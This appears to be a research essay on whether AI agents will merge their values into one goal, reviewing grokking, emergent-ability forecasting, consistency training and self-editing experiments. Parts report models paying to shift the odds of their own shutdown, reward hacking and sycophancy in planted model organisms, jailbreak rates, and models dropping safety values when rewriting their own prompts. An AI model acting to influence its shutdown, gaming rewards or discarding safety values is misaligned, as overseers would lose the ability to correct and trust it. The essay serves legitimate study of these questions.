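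The follow-up also tested whether the language models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, after which its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, after which it would score 9. It can spend effort to change these chances to 25% and 75%, but its work would then score 1 after an early shutdown or 7 after a late one. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, even though the work scores lower whichever shutdown happens. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown should refuse. Accepting would be like agreeing to settle something by tossing a coin and then paying to bias the coin.

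If this argument is right, avoiding waste helps to preserve the gap in an agent's preferences. The models behaved this way only in part. Qwen3-14B paid in 87.0% of its answers after ordinary fine-tuning and in 67.7% after training with the special reward. For Gemma 4 12B, the share fell only from 98.4% to 93.4%. In a further test with smaller gains from paying, Qwen's share fell from 70.9% to 44.6%. The models still paid in only 3–8% of answers when paying also lowered the expected score, so the special reward had not just made them erratic. But in the main test all four models usually chose as if they were maximising expected score, so their lack of preference did not fully carry over from one kind of choice to another.

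### What a toy setting must contain

The maze network and the agents trained with the special reward refute the view that training always removes multiple goals and incomplete preferences, but a defender of the threshold claim need not hold that view. The maze network picks each move from a picture and cannot examine or change its own goals. Having two goals also does it little harm, because a run ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so the mouse can't waste time going back and forth between the cheese and the corner. The grid agents earned more reward by keeping their preferences incomplete. The prompts asked the language models to consider what they wanted before deciding, but training rewarded them for then choosing at random. A defender and a sceptic would both have predicted these results, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1.

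A toy experiment would count against a defender who expects agents to unify their own values if it met these conditions:

- The agent has at least two values that win in different situations, and no single fixed scale predicts its choices as well.
- The conflict makes the agent lose something by its own standards.
- The agent can discover the loss, which requires some record of its choices in different situations.
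- The agent can change its values, and the change lasts.
- Nothing in the training rewards the agent for keeping its values separate.
- The test correctly reports unification in a comparison agent built to have one goal.

The condition about loss is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose an agent collects coins and gems in two rooms. In the red room it can take three coins or one gem, and it takes the gem. In the blue room it can take one coin or one gem, and it takes the coin. It leaves with one coin and one gem, but the opposite choice in each room would have given it three coins and one gem. If the agent cares about its total of each, it has lost two coins, however it weighs coins against gems. But if it cares about having a gem from the red room, it has lost nothing, just as Grace's agent loses nothing by paying more for a red ball on Tuesdays. So before the experiment, the researchers would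 have to show that the agent prefers larger totals when nothing else differs.

Experimenters would also have to separate the agent's own revision from selection in training. If they kept training the agent and rewarding it for its final totals, the training could remove the inconsistency without the agent ever noticing it. That would be a fair test for a defender who thinks that selection unifies goals, because the agent would not need to be able to examine or change its values. For a defender who relies on reflection, the reward must stop before the agent gets the chance to revise itself.

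A defender could still answer that the agent was too weak to reason about its losses. To prepare for this, the researchers can check that the agent can solve the same problem for someone else, for example by picking the better pair of choices when it sees another agent's record. They should also repeat the experiment with agents of several sizes. If agents that pass this check see their own losses, can change, and still value gems differently in the two rooms, then the cause the defender proposed did not make them coherent. If they settle on one exchange rate, such as two coins for a gem, the researchers should test them in rooms they had not seen when they made the change, because an agent that has only corrected its choices in the red and blue rooms may choose differently in a green one.

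## Predicting an abrupt change from measurements taken before it

Nobody has yet seen an AI system merge its values into one goal, so nobody knows which measurements would predict it. But neural networks change abruptly in other ways, and researchers have recorded many of these changes from beginning to end, so they can check what someone could have predicted from the measurements taken before each change.

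### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly begins to get new examples right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside a small transformer during grokking.

The transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

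Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds by rotation. It places each number at an angle on a circle, combines the angles for a and b, and gives each possible answer c approximately this score:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k takes five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the researchers call key frequencies, and each αₖ is a weight. If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. With all the weights set to 1, the correct answer scores 5. An answer that is off by one scores about −2, because four of its five cosines are negative. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Deleting any key frequency from the outputs made the network much worse, while deleting everything else made it slightly better.

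The researchers used this knowledge to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when its outputs contain only the key frequencies, so it falls as the network builds the rotation method. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the outputs. It rises as the network comes to rely on rotation even for pairs it has memorised.

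| Epochs | Ordinary error | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on the others | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on the other pairs | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary scores hardly moved while the network was building the method it later used. The sudden improvement came when it discarded the memorised answers. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the network's weights during training, drove this process, and networks trained without it or a similar pressure did not grok. A constant pressure can therefore have a late and sudden effect, as the gradual version of the threshold claim requires.

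But nobody could have used these two measures as a warning, because both depend on the five key frequencies, which the researchers identified by analyzing the network after training. At epoch 1,400 they would not have known which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the change will happen, even with these measures.

Training and test accuracy don't predict the change either. Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require decoding the network's method. It tracks how evenly the network spreads its internal activity over different directions, and this evenness falls below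 a critical value before the network generalises. However, the critical value differs between tasks, so researchers would probably have to watch a network generalise on a new task before they knew the value for that task.

### Forecasts made in advance

To show that a precursor is useful, researchers must use it to make a forecast before they know the outcome. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, if "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a model with this ability predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Earlier research had shown that a model develops a previous-token head before it develops induction. An attention head is a component that draws information from other positions in the text, and a previous-token head draws it from the token just before the current one.

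Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head reached a set strength a median of 975 steps before induction, and the models reached that strength in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction. A rule based on training error predicted the order equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the change had practically begun.

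Howe finalized and published the forecasting rule before testing it on new models. For each model, the rule gave a 300-step window in which the model should acquire induction. All ten models of a different width did so within their windows, as did nine of the ten trained on a different artificial language.

Howe also checked for false alarms by training models that could not acquire induction, for example because their training text contained no repetition. In the first language, the previous-token head never formed in these models. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The head formed in all ten models that could not acquire induction, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Howe eliminated them by adding a second condition to the rule, an early sign of the copying behaviour itself.

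A fixed gap of 975 steps also failed as a predictor, because halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, more than doubled the gap. But across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the change, so a model that sets off the alarm at step 5,000 should acquire induction at about step 5,950. A forecast based on this proportion succeeded in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

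These results are evidence that abrupt changes can have measurable precursors. They are weaker evidence that people will recognise a precursor in time, because researchers knew what to look for only after seeing other models acquire induction. Howe also reports measures that failed. One, from earlier work on grokking, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs because it had mostly detected Howe's own changes to the training.

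### Jumps between small and large language models

The threshold claim is about differences between weaker and stronger systems, so jumps between models of different sizes are a closer comparison than jumps within one training run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion.

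Another of their examples shows how people can mistake a flat trend for a limit of the method. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meaning when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the change of architecture they had proposed.

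Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers keep score. If a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is:

P(success) = pⁿ

This assumes that mistakes are independent, which is only approximately true. For a task with 50 steps, the formula gives:

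| Accuracy per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

Raising the accuracy of each step by nine percentage points takes the model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 tasks in such a test, so it may seem to lack the ability completely.

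Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and with more test questions even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

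A pass-or-fail test for goal unification could create a jump in the same way. If an agent passes only when one goal predicts its choices in all 50 test situations, an increase in the goal's accuracy in each situation from 90% to 99% could raise the share of agents that pass from 0.5% to about 60%. The practical difference could still be large, just as an assistant that completes 60% of long jobs is far more useful than one that completes hardly any.

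### Jumps that remain with better scoring

How a task is scored does not explain every jump. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, they measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct next number. This measure is continuous, yet it stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The timing varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

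Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the version just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that learning these patterns had been the obstacle. They needed the later version to know which patterns to copy, so they could use this method to explain a jump but not to predict one.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that sudden jumps in performance can coexist with a gradual trend. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well and another that failed. The groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure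 to success, but the share of successful models mostly grew gradually.

There was also a real threshold. No single-layer network learned to add longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful models appeared suddenly once the networks had enough layers. But the first successes came at a much smaller size than the one at which most models succeeded. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

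The same could be true of goal unification. If one training run in ten at a certain size produced an agent with a single goal, a developer who trained one model would have a 90% chance of missing it. A researcher who trained 20 small agents would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one such agent. Finding no unification in the single finished version of each commercial model is therefore weak evidence of how often the same training would produce it.

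Continuous scores can also be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined multiple-choice results in five families of models. In one science test, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute for about 90% of the questions. A score that compared the correct answer with the wrong options correlated strongly with compute for only about 40%.

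The reason is that the probability a model gives to the correct answer can rise while the probability it gives to a wrong answer rises more. If the correct answer goes from 10% to 20% and the only alternative goes from 5% to 30%, the correct answer's share of their combined probability falls from 67% to 40%. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure that the 2023 paper had used to smooth out jumps, did not make the results predictable again. Preference tests also make models choose between fixed options, so their results may be hard to predict for the same reason.

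### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict jumps using only models that had not yet made them. They discovered that fine-tuning a model on a task moves the jump to weaker models, and that more training examples move it further. They described a model's score by:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

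L is the model's error in predicting ordinary text, so a lower L means a more capable model. The score stays at its floor, B, until L falls below the threshold E, and A sets how fast it rises after that. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimate k, α and C from fine-tuned models, then calculate the threshold for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. In a hypothetical case, the threshold is an error of 2.3 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.1 with 1,000, and 1.9 with 100. If the pattern continues, a model that sees ten examples in its prompt will start to succeed when its error falls to 1.7.

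Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. For all four tests they used, the predicted threshold was close to the real one. By leaving out the more capable of the small models, they measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Test | Training compute at the jump, relative to the models behind the forecast |
|---|---|
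| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers compared different formulas on the same four tests, and they already knew where the jumps occurred. For a harder programming test, they predicted that the Llama 2 family would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the family's largest model had 70 billion. Snell and colleagues also note that OpenAI had forecast some results across a thousandfold increase in compute. Those forecasts concerned abilities that smaller models already showed to some degree.

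A method that can predict an abrupt change only within a fourfold increase in compute would be useful to a developer planning its next model, but it would not settle a dispute about a distant threshold. If goal unification needed 100 times the compute of present models, the method could not predict it until compute had grown 25-fold.

Researchers could adapt the method by fine-tuning models to pursue one goal in some settings and checking whether they also pursue it in others. If more capable models needed fewer fine-tuning examples to do this, the trend might indicate how capable a model would have to be to need none. But the result would mainly show how easily training can give a model one goal, not whether an agent would merge the values it already has.

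### Trends that reversed

Even a clear trend in smaller models can reverse in larger ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition for tasks on which larger language models do worse, gave awards to 11 tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models on these tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the competition. As model size increased, performance fell throughout on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

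Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a second, wrong task that a model may do instead of the right one. In their account, a small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the wrong task and scores worse than guessing, while a large model can ignore the wrong task. They did not test this explanation, but it fits an example in Wu and Lo (2024), *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An MMLU question on the second law of thermodynamics asks which way heat "doesn't" flow. On average, smaller models assigned 29% probability to an answer that would be right without the negation and 18% to the correct one.

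Wu and Lo also show that a flat trend can result from two changes that cancel out. They sorted MMLU questions by difficulty and compared 56 models. As training compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The overall score hardly changed while the two trends roughly offset each other, then jumped once both were rising. Wu and Lo could forecast the jump from models below it by fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions. However, they had located the jump using the full results, and they chose the shapes of their curves to match the patterns in those results.

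A trend can also reverse for the worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that resistance to prompt injection, in which a text contains an instruction the model should ignore, at first improved with model size but worsened in still larger models.

Preference coherence could also fall before it rises as agents become more capable. An agent that has just learned to notice the day of the week may begin to pay more for a red ball on Tuesdays. A more capable agent might notice that its prices vary and settle on one. A defender of the threshold claim who expects such a dip should say in advance at what capability level it will end.

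These reversals are not rare. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it fell, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in method also affected the results. On one test of common sense, performance followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in another, partly because the studies used different numbers of answer choices.

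Reliably predicting how performance on particular tasks changes with scale is still a challenge, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). Choosing between sets of training data is easier, because it requires predicting which set will produce a better model, not where either model's abilities will jump. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment that used very small models to make this choice. With continuous measures, the small models were over 80% predictive on several well-known tests while using 0.01% of the larger models' compute.

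### When a trend in coherence would justify a forecast

These cases suggest four conditions for extending a trend to more capable systems:

- A continuous quantity tied to the outcome: the quantity should change gradually, and there should be evidence that it belongs to the mechanism behind the outcome. Howe's false alarms show what can happen when a precursor forms for another reason.
- Several scales: the measurements should cover a wide range. Lourie and colleagues found that one task seemed to have no trend in a study of small models, but a trend appeared when the models covered a wider range of ability.
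- A stable training method: otherwise a change in the trend may come from the method and not from capability.
- A successful forecast out of range: someone should already have used the trend to predict a result beyond the measurements behind it, and been right.

No existing measure of coherence appears to meet all four.

| Measure | Tied to goal unification? | Several scales? | Stable training method? | Successful forecast out of range? |
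|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles in preferences | Not shown | Yes | No, the models come from many developers | None |
| Strict score on ladders of outcomes | Not shown | Three sizes in the main comparison | Uncertain | None |
| Error-incoherence | No, a system with one objective can score high | Yes | Roughly, within a model family | None |
| How well a ranking predicts choices in another setting | More directly than the others | No | No | None |

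Error-incoherence comes closest on scale and training method, since Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers of several sizes in the same way. Sohl-Dickstein's argument from scaling laws also leads to a testable forecast, though about errors rather than goals.

How well rankings carry over from one setting to another is the measure most closely linked to unification, but it has the least data, since Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether rankings carry over better in more capable models. Small agents would be a good place to start, because researchers can train many of them at each size with the same method. Suppose that a ranking from one setting achieves 10%, 20% and 30% of the possible improvement over chance in another setting, at three sizes, each ten times the last. The researchers could publish a forecast of 40% for the next size before training those agents. A result near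 40% would support the trend, while a result of 12% would show that the trend had ended by that size.

Researchers would also need to test the measure on agents in which unification can't occur, to learn how often it gives a false alarm. The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained to keep gaps in their preferences could work, as long as the special reward continued. If a proposed precursor rose as those agents became more competent, it would be a sign of competence and not of approaching unification.

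Finding agents that do unify is harder. Howe could measure the gap between the precursor and induction because many models acquired induction, and Snell and colleagues could check their thresholds against larger models that already showed the jump. Unless researchers observe at least one agent merging its own values, they can't learn how strong a precursor has to be or how long before the change it appears. They could still forecast the measure itself, but they wouldn't know what level should count as a warning.

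Even a series of successful forecasts would apply only to systems that learn in a similar way. Howe's fixed gap did not hold when the learning rate was halved, which is a much smaller change than letting an agent rewrite its own values.

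## Building the supposed cause into a weak system

Researchers who want to observe an agent merging its values could build the supposed cause into a weak system and check whether the effect follows. Biologists do something similar when they breed mice with a gene linked to a human disease, and AI safety researchers took the term "model organism" from them. Africa and Mani (2026) explain in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that the method is appealing because researchers know much more about a fault they planted in an AI model than about one that arose naturally. With a natural fault, they often don't know what is going on or which of several causes produced it.

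People who expect goals to unify have suggested several causes, and an experimenter can supply each of them:

- Losses to exploiters: let other agents profit from a model's inconsistent choices, and train the model to avoid the losses.
- Long-horizon training: reward the model only for the result of a long task, so that values which undo each other's work become costly.
- Reflection: have the model compare its choices in different situations and look for a principle behind them.
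- Power to edit itself: let the model's conclusions change how it behaves from then on.

Reflection and self-editing probably need to be built in together. Reflection has no lasting effect on an agent that cannot change, and an agent that edits itself without reflecting has no particular reason to become more unified.

### How reflection could merge values

Richard Ngo describes one way this could happen in *Value systematization* (2023). He defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In his clearest example, utilitarianism, someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions and comes to see most of them as ways of increasing welfare, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

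On Ngo's account, an agent has to trade simplicity against conservatism, which is the preservation of its existing values. He gives no formula, but a toy calculation shows how the balance could tip. Suppose an agent faces n kinds of conflict between its values, and remembering a separate answer to each costs one point. A single principle costs ten points to represent. It also overturns a tenth of the old answers, and the agent counts each one it loses as a cost of w points. The agent will adopt the principle if:

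10 + 0.1 × w × n < n

If w is 4, the agent keeps its separate answers when it faces 16 kinds of conflict and switches to a general principle when it faces 17. If w is 10 or more, it never switches. The same process could therefore produce a sharp threshold in one agent and none in another. A weak agent might also keep its values separate because it faces too few situations for a general principle to be worthwhile.

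Ngo thinks either training or the agent's own reasoning could drive the process. Training tends to favour simple solutions, as in grokking. Or a model could work out which new values would best sum up its old ones, and further training could write its conclusions into its weights. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory, but thinks bargaining between shards could leave some with almost no power. For example, a person who valued honesty for itself might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it was useful.

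He also describes an opposite process, in which an AI that values resources in general might come to value only money if money is the only resource in its later training. He points out that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and he suspects that AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

Ruthenis objected in the comments that an agent which values X, Y and Z has no reason to rewrite itself to value W, even if W sums them up. It could use W as a shortcut in planning and still check the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, and that a highly capable mind will probably have ways to notice and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. Ruthenis answered that people with conflicting values hesitate but still act on whichever value is stronger.

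Another commenter suggested that an agent could settle a conflict by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". An agent that did this every time would resolve every conflict it met without getting any closer to a single goal, so an experiment on reflection, like the one with coins and gems, has to test the agent on conflicts it did not consider when it revised its values.

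### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models edit their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Every model started with an empty prompt. In each round it drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Each model did three runs with no assigned goal, three with the goal of becoming happier, and three with the goal of becoming better in whatever sense it chose.

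Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared they had finished in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model was still replacing about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt each round.

One of Sonnet's happiness runs looks like systematization, but the evidence is weak. Its prompt went from 269 words to 371, then to 188, 73 and 50, and finally to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The stated reason was that values generate behaviour, so instructions for carrying them out are unnecessary. The final prompt still lists several values, though, and gives little guidance on what to do when they conflict. Its brevity also proves little, because all of Sonnet's earlier training was still in place.

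Gemini 3 Pro kept returning to identities it had dropped. In one happiness run, it called itself the Weaver, then decided that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow, and became the Gardener. It then became Resonance, then the Prism, and two rounds later the Weaver again. Within 20 rounds, the Gardener replaced the Weaver three times. If each replacement expressed a preference, those preferences formed a cycle, and the ability to edit itself let the model act on them without removing the cycle.

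For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs, usually from the first prompt. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model's revisions dropped the vocabulary an earlier prompt had used for at least one core value, such as helpfulness or safety.

These results describe the content of the prompts. To test whether the edits changed the models' answers, Stroganov took test questions the models had used in their improvement runs and generated answers under the old and new prompts. The same model then judged each pair twice, once in each order, without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. Opus preferred the answer from its newer prompt in 7 of 10 comparisons. GPT-4o showed no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons, so its many rounds of self-modification may have changed very little.

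The models were also poor at judging their own changes. In 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs, they never considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. The set-up did not give any model conflicting values or make it lose anything by having them. A defender of the threshold claim who expects reflection to unify values can fairly say the experiment supplied only part of the supposed cause.

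*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether reflection makes models' behaviour match their stated values. A model rates how far each of ten values should guide advice to a user in a given scenario. It then writes its reply, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. The study concludes that this reasoning fails to align the models' values and actions. Reasoning did raise most models' scores on the ladders of outcomes, so it may make a model's choices within one questionnaire more consistent without making the model act on the same values elsewhere.

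### Rewarding consistency directly

Developers can also reward a model for behaving the same way in different circumstances. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a team that includes both Alex Turner and Rohin Shah, did this with pairs of prompts. One prompt asks a plain question, and the other adds something that should make no difference, such as the user's belief in a wrong answer. In output training, the model answers the plain question and then learns to give the same response to the altered one. In activation training, it learns to make its internal activations, h, match those that the original model had on the plain prompt, h₀:

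loss = average of ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖²

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The last column gives the share of the original failures that output training removed.

| Model | Before | Activation training | Output training | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 31% |
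| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 23% |

Training directly for consistency therefore worked even on a model with 2 billion parameters, with no sign of a threshold in this range. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, output training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. On one test, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

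The two methods changed models in different ways. As output training made Gemma 3 4B respond more consistently, its activations on the paired prompts moved further apart. Two prompts can lead to the same behaviour through different internal processes, so matching behaviour is weak evidence that anything inside the model has merged.

Ignoring a user's opinion about an exam question is also far from having one goal. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied consistency training to persona drift, in which a model's character changes during a conversation. Training against persona drift is closer to unification, but the developers still choose which differences between situations the model should ignore.

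Africa and Mani asked what happens when a model that already has a fault is made to agree with itself. They built 108 model organisms from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested seven consistency methods on them in 602 runs. Some organisms were sycophantic, meaning they agreed with users who were wrong. Others exploited flaws in how a task is scored, which is called reward hacking. Across all the methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25% and mostly grew.

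Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whichever behaviour is most stable. Sycophantic answers all followed much the same template, while reward hacking took many forms. Their suggestion would also explain why Irpan and colleagues saw sycophancy fall, since their models usually gave good answers to the plain prompts. If values respond the same way, consistency training would let the most stable value displace the others rather than lead the model to a principle that covers them all.

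In a control experiment, training models on their own answers without selecting for consistency reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so the drop may have little to do with consistency. Sycophancy did not grow in the control, which suggests that selecting for consistency caused the growth seen in the main experiment. In exploratory tests on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking grew. If that holds up, a finding about consistency pressure in small models could reverse in larger ones.

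### Training against a trader

Losses to exploiters are the cause closest to the original money-pump argument. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained language models against a program that bets on inconsistencies in their beliefs, not their values. If a model gives a 70% probability to a claim and 50% to its negation, a trader can sell it two bets for $1.20 in total, one on the claim and one on its negation, each paying $1 if correct. The trader then pays out exactly $1 whichever is true.

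Before training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were open to guaranteed losses of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training against the trader cut losses on negations about a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern of inconsistency that the training had not covered. But in half of these runs, the model ended up giving uninformative answers. A model that assigns 50% to everything can't lose to this trader, because each claim and its negation add up to 100%. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities solved the problem.

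An agent could avoid a money pump in a similarly trivial way, by refusing every trade or becoming indifferent to everything. An experiment on values would have to check that the agent still cares about what it cared about before.

Dragonevskiy also proves that better prediction alone need not remove inconsistency. Suppose half the writers in a collection of text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it tend to write formally. A perfect predictor might give the claim a 70% probability in formal writing and 30% in informal writing. Someone could then sell the predictor a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents in formal writing and buy it back for 30 cents in informal writing, for a certain profit of 40 cents. More data or a larger model would not help, because the predictor is already perfect. An argument that scale will unify a model's values therefore needs a source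 of pressure other than text prediction.

### An effect that also appears in small models

Researchers can sometimes reproduce in small models an effect first reported in larger ones. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers in this area also report how "coherent" such models are, but they mean that the answers are readable and make sense, not that the model's values form a single goal.

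Narrow training can affect a model's behaviour on many subjects while leaving most of its answers normal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples. The researchers asked each model 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned.

The success of this research is only partly encouraging for tests of the threshold claim. The researchers could recognise the effect in small models because they already knew what it looked like in large ones. Nobody has a large model with unified goals for comparison.

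### Varying the cause and the size separately

More capable models usually differ from weaker ones in many ways at once, so comparing finished models can't show what produces unification. A better experiment would vary the strength of the supposed cause independently of model size.

Researchers could test reflection combined with self-editing by taking models of four sizes from one family and training each to have two conflicting values, with each value taking priority in different situations. They would confirm that the conflict leaves the model worse off by its own standards, as with the coins and gems. Each model would then review a record of its choices and write down how to resolve the conflicts, and the researchers would train it to follow its own decision. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this general kind of training in *Position*, to make a model's behaviour consistent with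 its own description of it. The dose would be the number of review rounds, such as 0, 1, 4 or 16.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that could structure each round. The model revisits one situation at a time and decides again what to do there, given what it does in all the others. Under certain conditions, repeating this leads towards the set of behaviours that is most predictable as a whole. Qiu and colleagues compare the outcome to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state someone reaches by revising principles and judgments until the two are consistent. They developed the procedure to make answers more accurate, so using it on values would be a new application.

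A comparison group should receive the same amount of training on decisions that another model wrote. If the values of the models in this group merge just as much, the model's own reflection was not the cause. The control experiment by Africa and Mani shows why this comparison is necessary. The main experiment would need 320 agents, 20 for each of the 16 combinations of size and dose, plus the comparison group.

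The experiment would measure how well a ranking from one setting predicts choices in unrelated settings that the model did not consider during its review. As before, the score would be the share of the possible improvement over chance that the ranking achieves. The ladders in *Incoherent Values?* could serve as another test. The paper also suggests using them as a training reward, but researchers who did that would need a different test to measure the result.

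The same design works for the other causes. Researchers could lengthen the tasks from 10 steps to 1,000, or raise the share of trades in which the model faces an exploiter.

### What the results would mean

These invented scores show four possible patterns for the smallest and largest models:

| Pattern | Small, no review | Small, 16 rounds | Large, no review | Large, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
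| Cause works at any size | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Cause needs capability | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Capability works alone | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Neither works | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

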